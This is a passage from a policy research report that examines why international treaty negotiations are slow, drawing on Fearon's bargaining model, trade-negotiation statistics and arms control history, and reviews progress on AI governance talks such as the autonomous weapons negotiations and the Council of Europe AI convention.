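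SALT II and START I were narrow in scope but still took a long time to negotiate, so narrow scope can't be enough by itself to make negotiations quick. It helps mainly by letting negotiators remove the question that is holding them up. They left out underground tests in 1963 and chemical weapons in 1971. Removing a question helps less if the rest of the treaty still depends on it, as happened with the Pandemic Agreement when governments moved the hardest question into an annex but made everything else depend on that annex.

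The evidence that verification slows negotiations is more mixed. An attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed after six and a half years, and inspections clearly slowed the chemical weapons talks. But New START and the comprehensive test ban both included inspections and took less than three years each. Much of the technical work for both treaties was complete before the final negotiation began. The slow steps seem to be designing an inspection system from scratch and persuading governments to accept one for the first time.

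Superpower leadership looks less like a separate cause once these four causes are taken into account. The Space Studies Institute study credits Washington and Moscow with pressing for the Outer Space Treaty, and suggests that it might have taken longer without that pressure. This is plausible, because a joint draft saves other governments from comparing rival texts, and few of them want to block something both superpowers support. But the superpowers could lead in this way only after they had agreed with each other, and it worked best where they were also the main states the treaty had to restrain. In 1974 they promised to lead on chemical weapons, but they had nothing to submit.

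The number of governments also matters less than the original contrast suggests. Large groups wrote the accident, ozone and landmine treaties in under a year. Adding governments probably slows drafting when each has something to lose and can block the text, as at the law of the sea conference. But the cases do not show that group size alone is a serious obstacle.

Urgency helped some negotiations, partly because it led delegates to attempt less. In 1966 many governments expected people to land on the Moon soon and wanted rules in place first. Dembling, a member of the American delegation, recalls that the Legal Subcommittee wanted "maximum results in a minimum time" and so limited itself to essential and urgent issues.

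## What bargaining theory says about delay

The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to agree on START I, which they signed in 1991. This delay is puzzling, because governments that would all gain from a treaty lose some of that gain every year they go without one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that governments delay because they disagree about which treaty to make, and each hopes the other will give way first. Many later studies of negotiating time build on this explanation.

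### Holding out for better terms

Earlier theorists had compared cooperation between states to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They thought cooperation was more likely when states expected to deal with each other for a long time, which political scientists call a long "shadow of the future", because the threat of retaliation could then deter cheating.

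Fearon objected that there are always many ways to write a treaty, and that states have to choose one before they can enforce it. His model therefore has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over two versions of a treaty. Both states would rather have either version than no treaty, but each prefers a different one, so they hold out until one of them concedes, in what economists call a war of attrition. In the second phase, the states keep the treaty or break it. A state that cheats benefits until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good.

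Fearon solves the second phase first because negotiators think ahead to it. States are more likely to keep a treaty if they can detect cheating quickly, gain little from it, lose a lot when cooperation ends, and care about the future. A lopsided treaty is harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. States have a reason to hold out for their preferred version only if they expect both versions to hold. If only one would hold, they have no choice to bargain over, and if neither would, they have no reason to negotiate seriously.

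The gain from holding out is the difference between the better and worse terms, added up over the life of the treaty. Fearon writes it as (x − y)/r, where x and y are the yearly values of the better and worse terms to the first state and r is the rate at which governments discount the future. If the better terms are worth 1 a year more, the gain is 10 at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 20 at a rate of 5 per cent. So when governments discount the future less, a treaty is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to bargain hard over its terms.

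The same reasoning applies to agreements that last only a short time. Central banks that want to steady a currency for a few months have little to gain from a long dispute over who does what. A border may last for generations, so each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. Russia and Japan have gone without a settlement over the Kuril Islands for decades, even though this has cost both countries trade and investment.

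### A worked example

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two states prefer different versions of a treaty. Getting its preferred version is worth D = 4 more to each state than conceding, and each year of delay reduces each state's payoff by c = 1.

Neither state can plan to concede on a known date, because the other would wait for it. In the "mixed equilibrium" of this game, each state has a steady chance of conceding at any moment, just large enough to leave the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. By waiting another month, a state loses c/12 and gains, on average, D multiplied by the chance that the other side concedes that month. The loss and the gain are equal when the other side concedes at a rate of c/D a year, which here is a quarter, or about 2 per cent a month. A concession by either state ends the dispute, so the two rates add up to 2c/D, and the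 expected delay is D/(2c), or two years.

| D | c | Expected delay | Chance of agreement within a year | Chance of no agreement after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 years | 39% | 8% |
| 8 | 1 | 4 years | 22% | 29% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 year | 63% | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 weeks | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Doubling D doubles the delay. If the better terms are worth 1 a year and discounting is ignored, D is 4 for a treaty expected to last four years and 8 for one expected to last eight.

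The last row resembles a ban on a weapon that neither side wants. The exact terms hardly matter to either government, so D is near zero and agreement is quick. The three fast treaties could be open-ended and still take little time to draft because a tiny yearly stake stays small even over many years.

The table also shows how much the length of a negotiation in the model depends on chance. With D at 4 and c at 1, about four in ten negotiations would finish within a year, while one in twelve would last more than five years. A single long negotiation is therefore weak evidence that the stakes were high.

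Fearon's model does not always produce a stalemate when governments care about the future. In his numerical example, the better deal is 20 per cent better than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the game's slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. In other equilibria, one side may concede at the start.

### Who can afford to wait

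A state that is ahead may lose nothing from delay, or even gain from it, in which case its c is zero or negative. In the model, such a state never concedes, because it never does better by accepting the other side's version. A treaty is then possible only on the leader's terms, and only if the other state prefers those terms to no treaty.

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way in a June 1955 memo that Fearon quotes. He argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that expected to win a race to build advanced AI might think the same.

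The simple model gives an odd result when delay harms one state more than the other. Each state must concede at a rate that keeps its rival indifferent between waiting and giving in, so that rate depends on how much delay harms the rival. If delay becomes half as harmful to one state, its rival concedes at half the rate, and the state less harmed by waiting becomes the one more likely to give in first. Fearon's second version gives a more believable result by assuming that each state knows how much delay harms it but not how much it harms its rival. States that are harmed less then hold out longer, and they prove that they are harmed less by waiting. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) extends this kind of model to larger, unequal groups. There too, impatient players and those who value the shared benefit most are less willing to wait.

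Greater patience still lengthens the delay in Fearon's second version. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first concession, which ends the dispute, comes after about three years on average. The article gives the average delay as about ten years, but that is how long the more stubborn state would have held out.

Deadlines can give governments more to lose by waiting, if they believe the deadlines will hold. Fearon writes that the deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves have been largely useless. But the main concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, governments let similar deadlines pass, and the American administration obtained an extension.

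### The possibility of compromise

Fearon's most restrictive assumption is that only two versions of the treaty are possible, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise between them. If negotiators can make any offer and know how much the other side values a deal, standard models predict immediate agreement, however patient they are. If they are unsure how much the other side values a deal, the predictions conflict. In some models delay disappears as negotiators become more patient, and in others it grows without limit.

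A government may also refuse a compromise because it would set a precedent. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies two players who bargain repeatedly and start each round from their last agreement, which gives them a reason to resist concessions. Patience makes long standoffs possible but not inevitable. If committing to a position reduces the players' payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which very patient players lose almost nothing to conflict.

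Diplomats often hold to fixed positions instead of making a series of small offers. Fearon suggests one reason is that each new offer may need the agreement of several ministries and interest groups at home. American officials, for example, had to settle four disputes among themselves before submitting a first draft of the Seabed Treaty.

### Talks that never become serious

States do not bargain seriously over a treaty they could not enforce, so the negotiations that historians can study are an unusual sample. In the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American envoy that inspectors would spy as surely as a mouse goes for cheese. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used arms control proposals mainly to win over public opinion.

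Serious bargaining began on subjects that each side could monitor from a distance. Satellites made it possible to count missile launchers, and the main disputes in the talks that led to the first SALT agreements of 1972 were about numbers and which weapons to include. Fearon concludes that studies of actual negotiations can make verification look less important than it is. Drafting times have the same bias, since a subject on which nobody could check compliance may never reach the drafting stage and so have no drafting time to measure.

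### Why unanimity can slow a large group

Fearon's model has only two states. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, modelled a larger group that has to divide a fixed gain. Each session has three steps:

1. Every member commits itself to a minimum share, for example by making a public promise or giving its delegate strict instructions.
2. Some of these commitments fail, perhaps because new information gives a government an excuse to change its position.
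3. A randomly chosen member proposes a division. Members whose commitments have held must reject anything below their minimum.

If the proposal fails, the group tries again in the next session, and the delay makes the gain worth less.

When every member has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which they all demand so much that they cannot reach a deal if two or more commitments hold. No member gains by lowering its demand alone, because it would have to give up its whole advantage to make a deal more likely. There may also be an equilibrium in which everyone asks for an equal share and the group agrees at once, but only if commitments are reliable enough. Otherwise a member does better by asking for more and betting that someone else's commitment will fail.

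The formulas in Miettinen and Vanberg's working paper show how quickly the problem grows with the size of the group:

| Members | Chance of a commitment holding that is needed for immediate agreement | Average number of sessions in the slowest symmetric equilibrium, if half of commitments hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 63% | 2 |
| 5 | 82% | 5 |
| 10 | 92% | 93 |

With forty members, about the size of the Geneva committee in the 1980s, the required chance rises to 98 per cent.

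Long gaps between sessions make delay worse because they give commitments more time to fail, which encourages members to overreach. If ten governments take part and each one's position lasts two years on average before something undermines it, they would have to meet at least every two months for immediate agreement to be an equilibrium. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that unanimity does the most damage when groups are large and sessions are far apart. Frequent meetings do not guarantee speed, because the slow equilibrium still exists. The result also assumes that governments can renew their commitments before every session, however soon it comes.

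In this model, any voting rule that requires less than unanimity removes the inefficiency, even one that requires all members but one to agree. A member that asks for too much risks being left out of the deal, so members compete to ask for less.

Laboratory experiments support the direction of this result, but the difference they find between the rules is less sharp. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) had 101 participants at Oxford divide sums of money that halved after each failed round. In groups of three, 88 per cent of first proposals passed under majority rule and 74 per cent under unanimity. In groups of seven, 75 and 67 per cent passed. Majority rule reduced delay but did not end it, and unanimity added no more delay in the larger groups than in the smaller ones, though the experimenters had expected it to. In *Voting rules in multilateral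 bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) let groups of three make and withdraw offers freely and again found delay under both rules, with more under unanimity.

Reaching agreement quickly is not always an advantage. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) studies groups whose gain might grow if they wait. In theory, such groups can settle too early under majority rule but not under unanimity, and the paper's experiment supported this prediction.

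### Consensus and texts agreed by two states

A consensus rule gives every government a veto, so these results help explain why the Geneva committee could stay stuck for years. They don't explain why the outer space committee produced a treaty in six months under the same rule. A likely reason is that most of its members had little to hold out for, since few could launch anything into orbit.

When two states agree on a core text first, most of the negotiation also has only two parties, and the model predicts much less delay. Other governments then have to accept the finished text or risk having no treaty. Private talks may help too, because a government that has made no public promises can change its position more easily. But the two powers still have to agree with each other, and four years of private talks on chemical weapons produced no draft. Other governments also still have reasons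 to hold out after a joint text is agreed, as the fourteen months of revisions to the Seabed Treaty show.

Chairmen's drafts work partly by limiting what a government can achieve with a single objection. Under von Wagner's rule for the chemical weapons text in 1992, a government could no longer block one clause and wait for a better offer.

Switching to a majority vote is less useful for treaties than for the groups in the model, because a state that loses the vote can refuse to join. As *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out, agreements between states need every party's signature to begin, but any one party can usually leave. In that paper's model, the full group may never form under these conditions. Fearon adds that threatening to exclude a state weakens its power to hold out only if the others can do without it, as France and Germany could when they threatened to create a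 free trade area without Britain in the 1980s.

### Where the theory fits badly

Fearon names three causes of delay that his model omits: the complexity of the subject, scientific disagreement, and the time it takes to build domestic support. All three mattered at the law of the sea conference, where delegates had to estimate the profits of seabed mines that no one had built, and where a change of American president delayed the talks.

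*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016) examined 198 trade negotiations and found that domestic politics also affected how long they took. Democracies finished faster than other governments, but lost this advantage when a new agreement went well beyond their earlier ones. The difference between the model agreements countries started from affected whether they began talks but not how long the talks took, contrary to Lechner and Wüthrich's expectation that larger differences would prolong them. This result is awkward for any theory that explains duration by the gap between positions, although this measure reflects differences in treaty design better than it reflects D.

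The chemical weapons talks only partly fit the model. Moscow's acceptance of challenge inspections in 1987 looks like the concession that should end a war of attrition, but the talks went on for another five years. In Fearon's model, states know what they want and agree on terms before enforcement begins. In Geneva, enforcement was the main subject of the bargaining, and governments were still finding out what they could accept. Britain used some of the delay to solve a real problem through practice inspections, time that would count as waste in a model of pure waiting.

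Seabed mining fits the theory much better. Governments fought over the rules while they expected large profits, and settled after falling metal prices had made those profits look small.

The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain, because the United States and the European Community started far apart on limits that were meant to last and still agreed within ten months. Perhaps damage to the ozone layer made delay more harmful, or the prospect of substitutes reduced the value of winning. Either explanation would fit the model, but nobody measured D or c before the talks began, and the model can fit almost any outcome if both are free to vary. Fearon acknowledged that discount rates are hard to measure and used the expected life of an agreement as a rough proxy, a link that later researchers could test statistically.

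## What statistical studies of negotiating time have found

Fearon's model implies that governments bargain harder over terms that will last, so permanent agreements should take longer to negotiate than temporary ones. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested this in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of agreements from different subject areas. Agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

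They conclude that negotiators who want a quick result can include an end date, though the agreement will be less durable. This advice assumes that end dates make negotiations faster, but governments may choose temporary agreements because they are already in a hurry or because the subject is minor. Sampling agreements at random does not solve this problem, because governments still chose which agreements would have end dates.

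The finding can't explain the gap between the fast and slow treaties either, because none of the five has an end date. Negotiating time also varied widely among arms control treaties with a fixed term. New START, with a ten-year term, took 11 months to negotiate, while START I, with a fifteen-year term, took nine years. SALT II took about as long to negotiate as it was supposed to last.

### Who makes the first proposal

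Until the mid-2000s, political scientists had almost no systematic data on how governments negotiate treaties. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) introduced a database covering 170 agreements, which recorded how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) used 168 agreements to test several possible causes of delay, including the number of parties and how long the agreement was expected to last.

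The main result was that when an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN made the first proposal, talks on security took longer but talks on other subjects were shorter. A plausible explanation is that on technical subjects an organisation's staff can prepare a draft that governments trust, while on security the states with the weapons want to write the terms themselves. It is also possible that organisations make the first proposal on security mainly when no powerful state wants to, in which case the talks would be slow because those states lacked interest.

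Simonelli measured the time from the first written proposal to signature, which is close to drafting time. In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, Guest (2023) used the same data and reported an average of 2.9 years for all multilateral agreements since 1945 and 3.2 years for security agreements that a great power proposed. The security agreements proposed by great powers were therefore not unusually quick, though they might have taken longer without a great power's sponsorship.

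In the five original cases, who made the first proposal explains little about how long the negotiations took. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted the first drafts of the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention, but the Soviet Union and its allies also submitted the first draft of a chemical weapons treaty, twenty years before the final text.

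### The number of countries

The clearest estimate of the effect of group size comes from *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012), which covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Moser and Rose searched news reports for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal. The average gap was 28 months, with wide variation.

Moser and Rose used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the chance that a negotiation will end in a given period if it hasn't ended already, so a higher hazard means shorter talks. Suppose 100 negotiations are under way and 10 finish in the first month. The hazard for that month is 10 per cent. If 9 of the remaining 90 finish in the second month, the hazard is still 10 per cent.

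Their version, called a Cox model, writes the hazard as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that can rise or fall as talks go on, and each x is a characteristic of the negotiation, such as the number of countries. The β for each characteristic measures how strongly it raises or lowers the hazard. Researchers do not have to estimate the baseline, so they can compare large and small groups without knowing how the chance of a deal changes over time.

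The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of countries is −0.642, so multiplying the number of countries by k multiplies the hazard by k to the power −0.642. Doubling the number of countries reduces the hazard to 64 per cent of its former level. Going from 2 countries to 28 is a 14-fold increase, and 14 to the power −0.642 is about 0.18. In any given month, a negotiation among 28 countries is therefore about 18 per cent as likely to conclude as a similar negotiation between two.

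To convert this into time, suppose, for simplicity, that talks between two countries have a constant 5 per cent chance of concluding each month.

| Countries | Chance of concluding each month | Concluded within two years | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 71% | 20 months |
| 4 | 3.2% | 54% | 31 months |
| 10 | 1.8% | 35% | 56 months |
| 28 | 0.9% | 20% | 109 months |

The 18 per cent estimate is imprecise. Sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from about 9 to 36 per cent. Some of the agreements also included an existing trade bloc as a party, and a bloc may negotiate as a single unit. When Moser and Rose allowed for this, the coefficient shrank to −0.497, which would raise the 18 per cent to 27. When they also allowed for the involvement of the European Union and the United States, the coefficient was similar in size but no longer statistically distinguishable from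 zero.

Talks between countries in different regions were about half as likely to conclude at any given time as talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished faster, but population and the amount of trade between the partners had no measurable effect.

Findings about trade negotiations are only suggestive for arms control, because additional countries complicate the two kinds of talks differently. Each country in a trade negotiation has its own tariffs and protected industries, so every pair of members may have something to settle, and the number of pairs rises from one with two countries to 378 with 28. In a weapons ban, every state can often accept the same sentence. Trade negotiators can also leave out a difficult country and still have a useful agreement, which arms negotiators cannot do if that country has the weapons.

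Even taken at face value, the trade estimate explains only part of the difference between the five treaties. The Environmental Modification Convention had 31 negotiating governments and took sixteen months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 40 and took 150 months. If average length rises as the hazard falls, as in the table, the additional governments would lengthen a sixteen-month negotiation to only about nineteen months. The estimate is closer for the two treaties on the seabed. Going from the 26 governments that worked on the Seabed Treaty to the 160 at the law of the sea conference would extend 21 months to about five and a half years, and the conference took nearly eight and a half.

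About sixty governments wrote the nuclear accident convention in nine and a half weeks, although by this estimate a group that size should have been very slow. Group size may affect the odds of finishing quickly, but the treaty's subject can easily matter more.

### Seventy years of world trade talks

Moser and Rose also list the worldwide rounds of trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). These rounds are often cited as evidence that larger groups take longer to negotiate.

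| Round | Dates | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | from 2001 | 153 | more than 123 by 2012 |

From the first round to the Uruguay Round, the number of participants rose about fivefold and the length of the talks about fifteenfold. Moser and Rose describe the rounds as growing consistently longer as the number of participants increased, but the early rounds do not fit that description well. Torquay had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next two rounds had only 26 each and took 16 and 22 months.

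The agenda grew as well. Delegates in 1947 bargained over tariffs and cut about 45,000 of them in six months. The Tokyo Round also dealt with subsidies, technical standards and other barriers to trade. The Uruguay Round added services, patents and copyright, brought farming and textiles more fully under the rules, and created the WTO. By then governments had also made many of the easier tariff cuts, leaving tariffs on the industries they most wanted to protect.

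The regional estimate can roughly separate the effect of participant numbers from that of the agenda. With a coefficient of −0.642, an increase from 23 participants to 123 would make talks about three times as long. The 1947 round took six months, so the Uruguay Round would have taken about eighteen months on this basis, but it took 91. A wider and harder agenda probably accounts for much of the difference, although eight completed rounds are too few to measure its effect properly.

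### How far an agreement goes beyond earlier ones

Several trade studies have tried to measure the agenda directly. In *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, Mölders counted the provisions in trade agreements that go beyond WTO rules or cover subjects outside them. Agreements with more of these provisions took longer to negotiate and to ratify. Mölders advised governments that want a quick deal with a particular country to negotiate with it alone.

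In their study of 198 trade negotiations, Lechner and Wüthrich compared each new agreement with its members' earlier ones, and called the share of new or stronger commitments its relative scope. A long agreement can have a low relative scope if it mostly repeats earlier commitments. In their 2016 draft, democracies lost their speed advantage once about 19 per cent of the provisions went beyond earlier commitments. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards caused the most difficulty. Lechner and Wüthrich suggest that voters can't easily predict what unfamiliar provisions will do, so elected leaders ask for exceptions, which take time to negotiate.

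A later version of the analysis estimated that, among democracies, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of provisions that required a new commitment added about 279 days to a negotiation. This is a large effect, since the median negotiation lasted about 645 days. The shortest negotiation, between India and Sri Lanka, took 26 days, and the longest, between Australia and South Korea, took nearly fourteen years.

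The draft found that differences between the countries' earlier agreements had no effect on how long talks took, but in the later version, countries with completely different earlier agreements took about 145 days longer than countries with an average difference. Both versions covered the same number of negotiations, so the result evidently depends on modeling choices, and neither version settles the question.

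The result on new commitments held up better, and it fits the arms control cases. New START, which reused rules from START I, was negotiated quickly. The chemical weapons talks took longer, and they asked most governments to accept international inspection of private factories for the first time. By this measure, every provision would be a new commitment for a government with no earlier treaty on the subject.

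### Simulated negotiations in the European Union

Statistics on past treaties cannot easily show why larger groups are slower, because larger groups usually have more varied interests too. In a computer simulation, researchers can change one factor at a time. Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* simulates negotiations in the EU Council, where ministers from the member states vote on laws.

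Each simulated government starts with a preferred policy, represented as a point on a square map. It tries to be in a group large enough to block a decision, because the others must then take its views into account. With 27 governments, passing a law takes 20 votes and blocking one takes 8. In each round, a government considers joining the nearest group if that group is at least as large as its own. It is more likely to join if it is impatient and the group's position is close to its own, or if the others have almost enough votes to pass a law without it.

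In Häge's simulation, talks lasted longer when there were more negotiators and when they were more patient. The spread of their preferences made only a marginal difference, and dividing them into opposing camps made none. Preferences had this little effect although Häge had chosen settings under which even a small difference in policy made a government much less likely to move.

The simulation's results agree with Moser and Rose on numbers and with Fearon on patience, but they conflict with research on actual EU laws. Häge notes that existing studies agree that talks take longer when member states want different things and less time when a majority can decide. One of the simulation's main assumptions is that governments fear being outvoted. They have no such fear in the Geneva disarmament committee, which decides by consensus, so the simulation is a weak guide to how long talks take there.

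### The talks that never finished

Most studies of negotiating time include only agreements that governments concluded, which introduces survivorship bias. Suppose ten negotiations start in the same year. Five finish after two years, and the other five are still going after ten. A researcher who counts only the signed agreements will report an average of two years, although the average for all ten is at least six.

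Hazard models can deal with part of the problem because they can use data on unfinished negotiations. If talks have lasted eight years without a result, the model can count them as not finishing in any of those years, even if no one knows when or whether they will end. But this works only if the data include unfinished talks. Moser and Rose took their cases from the WTO's list of signed agreements, so their sample had no talks that had failed to produce one. Their end date of 2009 also biased the sample toward quick talks, since a negotiation that began in 2006 could be included only if it finished within about three years.

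Lechner and Wüthrich corrected for a different kind of selection. Countries that expect an easy negotiation are more likely to start one, so the first stage of their model estimates which countries start trade talks. The model does not correct for talks that fail, because all 198 negotiations in their data ended in a signature.

Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, traced every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a regional or bilateral trade agreement between 1980 and 2020, and found 68 using press releases, archived web pages and leaked diplomatic cables. Konken counted a negotiation as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12.

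By that definition, 46 per cent of the attempts failed.

| | Failed talks | Successful and continuing talks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 31 | 37 |
| Average length | 37 months | 22 months |
| Average number of parties | 10 | 3 |

These averages imply that the two countries spent nearly three fifths of their negotiating months on talks that failed. A sample of signed agreements would leave those months out.

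The difference in the number of parties suggests that studies of signed agreements underestimate how much group size matters, because they include large groups that took longer to finish but not those that never finished. For example, about fifty countries held 21 rounds of talks on trade in services between 2013 and 2016, then stopped after Donald Trump's election. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months before giving up and negotiating with Honduras alone. However, the typical failed negotiation involved fewer than ten parties, and a few very large ones raise the average.

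Some of the talks failed for reasons other than the difficulty of reaching agreement, such as a new leader having other priorities or, in Thailand's talks with Canada, a military coup. Konken also found that failure became more likely as a country accumulated successful agreements. The predicted chance of failure rose from 34 per cent for a country with one earlier agreement to 74 per cent for one with fifteen. Konken's explanation is that a government with many trade deals loses less by walking away from another. The data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that countries negotiate the easiest agreements first.

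Konken and Lee (2020) had already argued for studying failed talks on investment as well as trade, partly because governments learn from their own failures. Arms control still lacks a comparable count. Guest looked for data on the share of proposed international agreements that governments go on to make, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

It is easy to find arms control negotiations that failed, such as the private American and Soviet talks on chemical weapons and the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but a list of concluded treaties would leave them out. The five treaties in the original contrast were also all concluded, so even "a decade or more" may be too short an estimate for a difficult negotiation.

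## How fast negotiations on AI have moved so far

The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention of May 2024, took 25 months to draft and does not cover national defence. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than twelve years without producing a treaty. The United States and China agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI only in September 2026.

| Process | Start | State in early December 2026 | Decision rule | Binding? |
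|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | May 2014 | Two more years to "elaborate" an instrument | Consensus of 128 states | Undecided |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | Adopted in May 2024, open for signature since September 2024 | Consensus in practice | Yes, for states that ratify |
| US–China talks | May 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 | Both governments must agree | No |
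| UN panel and dialogue on AI | September 2024 | Both created in August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | No |
| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | A British proposal for 2027 | G20 consensus | G20 declarations are not |

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person approving the strike, since May 2014. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. They were informal at first, and a formal group of experts began work in November 2017. In 2023, governments asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" by the end of 2026, without saying whether it would be binding.

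The CCW's review conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final agreement calls for new rules within two years but leaves open whether they will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments missed that deadline because they did not agree to negotiate.

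Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the week.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
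| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no decision on binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

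Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. But Farge also attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition. The conference's Swiss chair, however, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

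The length of the autonomous weapons talks depends on where the count starts. The first informal meeting was twelve and a half years ago. The count for the Chemical Weapons Convention started with a working group that at first could only define the issues. Counted the same way, the autonomous weapons talks began in November 2017 and have lasted nine years. If governments meet their new deadline, the talks will have taken about eleven years, close to the figure for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

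The consensus rule made the outcome weaker, because without it a majority could have voted to start negotiations. But the rule can't fully explain the outcome. Under the same convention and rule, governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions less than a year after authorising negotiations. The major military powers were willing to accept those protocols, but several of them want to stay free to develop autonomous weapons.

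These talks also complicate the argument that a weapon is easier to ban before anyone has it. In 2014 autonomous weapons were mostly a future concern, much as nuclear weapons on the seabed were in 1969. By 2026, alarm was growing about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few places, though not widely. Governments therefore had years to act early, but the states most likely to build the weapons never agreed to give them up. Unlike the weapons the superpowers banned in the 1960s and 1970s, autonomous weapons have looked useful to major armies from the start, which probably made an early ban much harder.

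Some observers now want to move the talks out of the CCW. The Mine Ban Convention is a precedent, because its supporters also gave up on consensus talks under the CCW. About 100 willing governments would be enough to do the same. But their treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, and its members might face autonomous weapons that they had renounced. Giving up mines was a smaller risk because they were easy to replace.

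### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee began negotiations in April 2022, and the Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. An earlier committee had spent 2019 to 2021 studying whether a treaty was feasible and what it should contain, so the drafters again had groundwork to build on.

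Besides the 46 members, the European Union and eleven other countries took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Twenty-five months is quick for a group of that size. The Pandemic Agreement took 39 months, not counting the time spent on its annex.

The main reason is probably that the convention avoids the questions on which governments would have disagreed most:

- Matters of national defence are outside its scope.
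- Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each party decides whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or to deal with the risks from companies by other measures.

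The convention would impose almost nothing on a company's work training a new model in its own data centre if the company showed the model to nobody outside, although a treaty to limit very capable AI would have to deal with that stage. The convention also has no international inspectors. Parties report on what they have done, and a conference of the parties reviews how the convention is working.

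The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign, on 5 September 2024. China took no part in the drafting, and Russia had left the Council in 2022. The convention shows that dozens of governments can write a binding text on AI in about two years if it demands fairly little of them. It is a much weaker guide to how long they would need to draft limits on military systems or on the development of new models.

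### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They did not issue a joint statement, and no second round followed before the Biden administration left office. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and had no provision for checking compliance.

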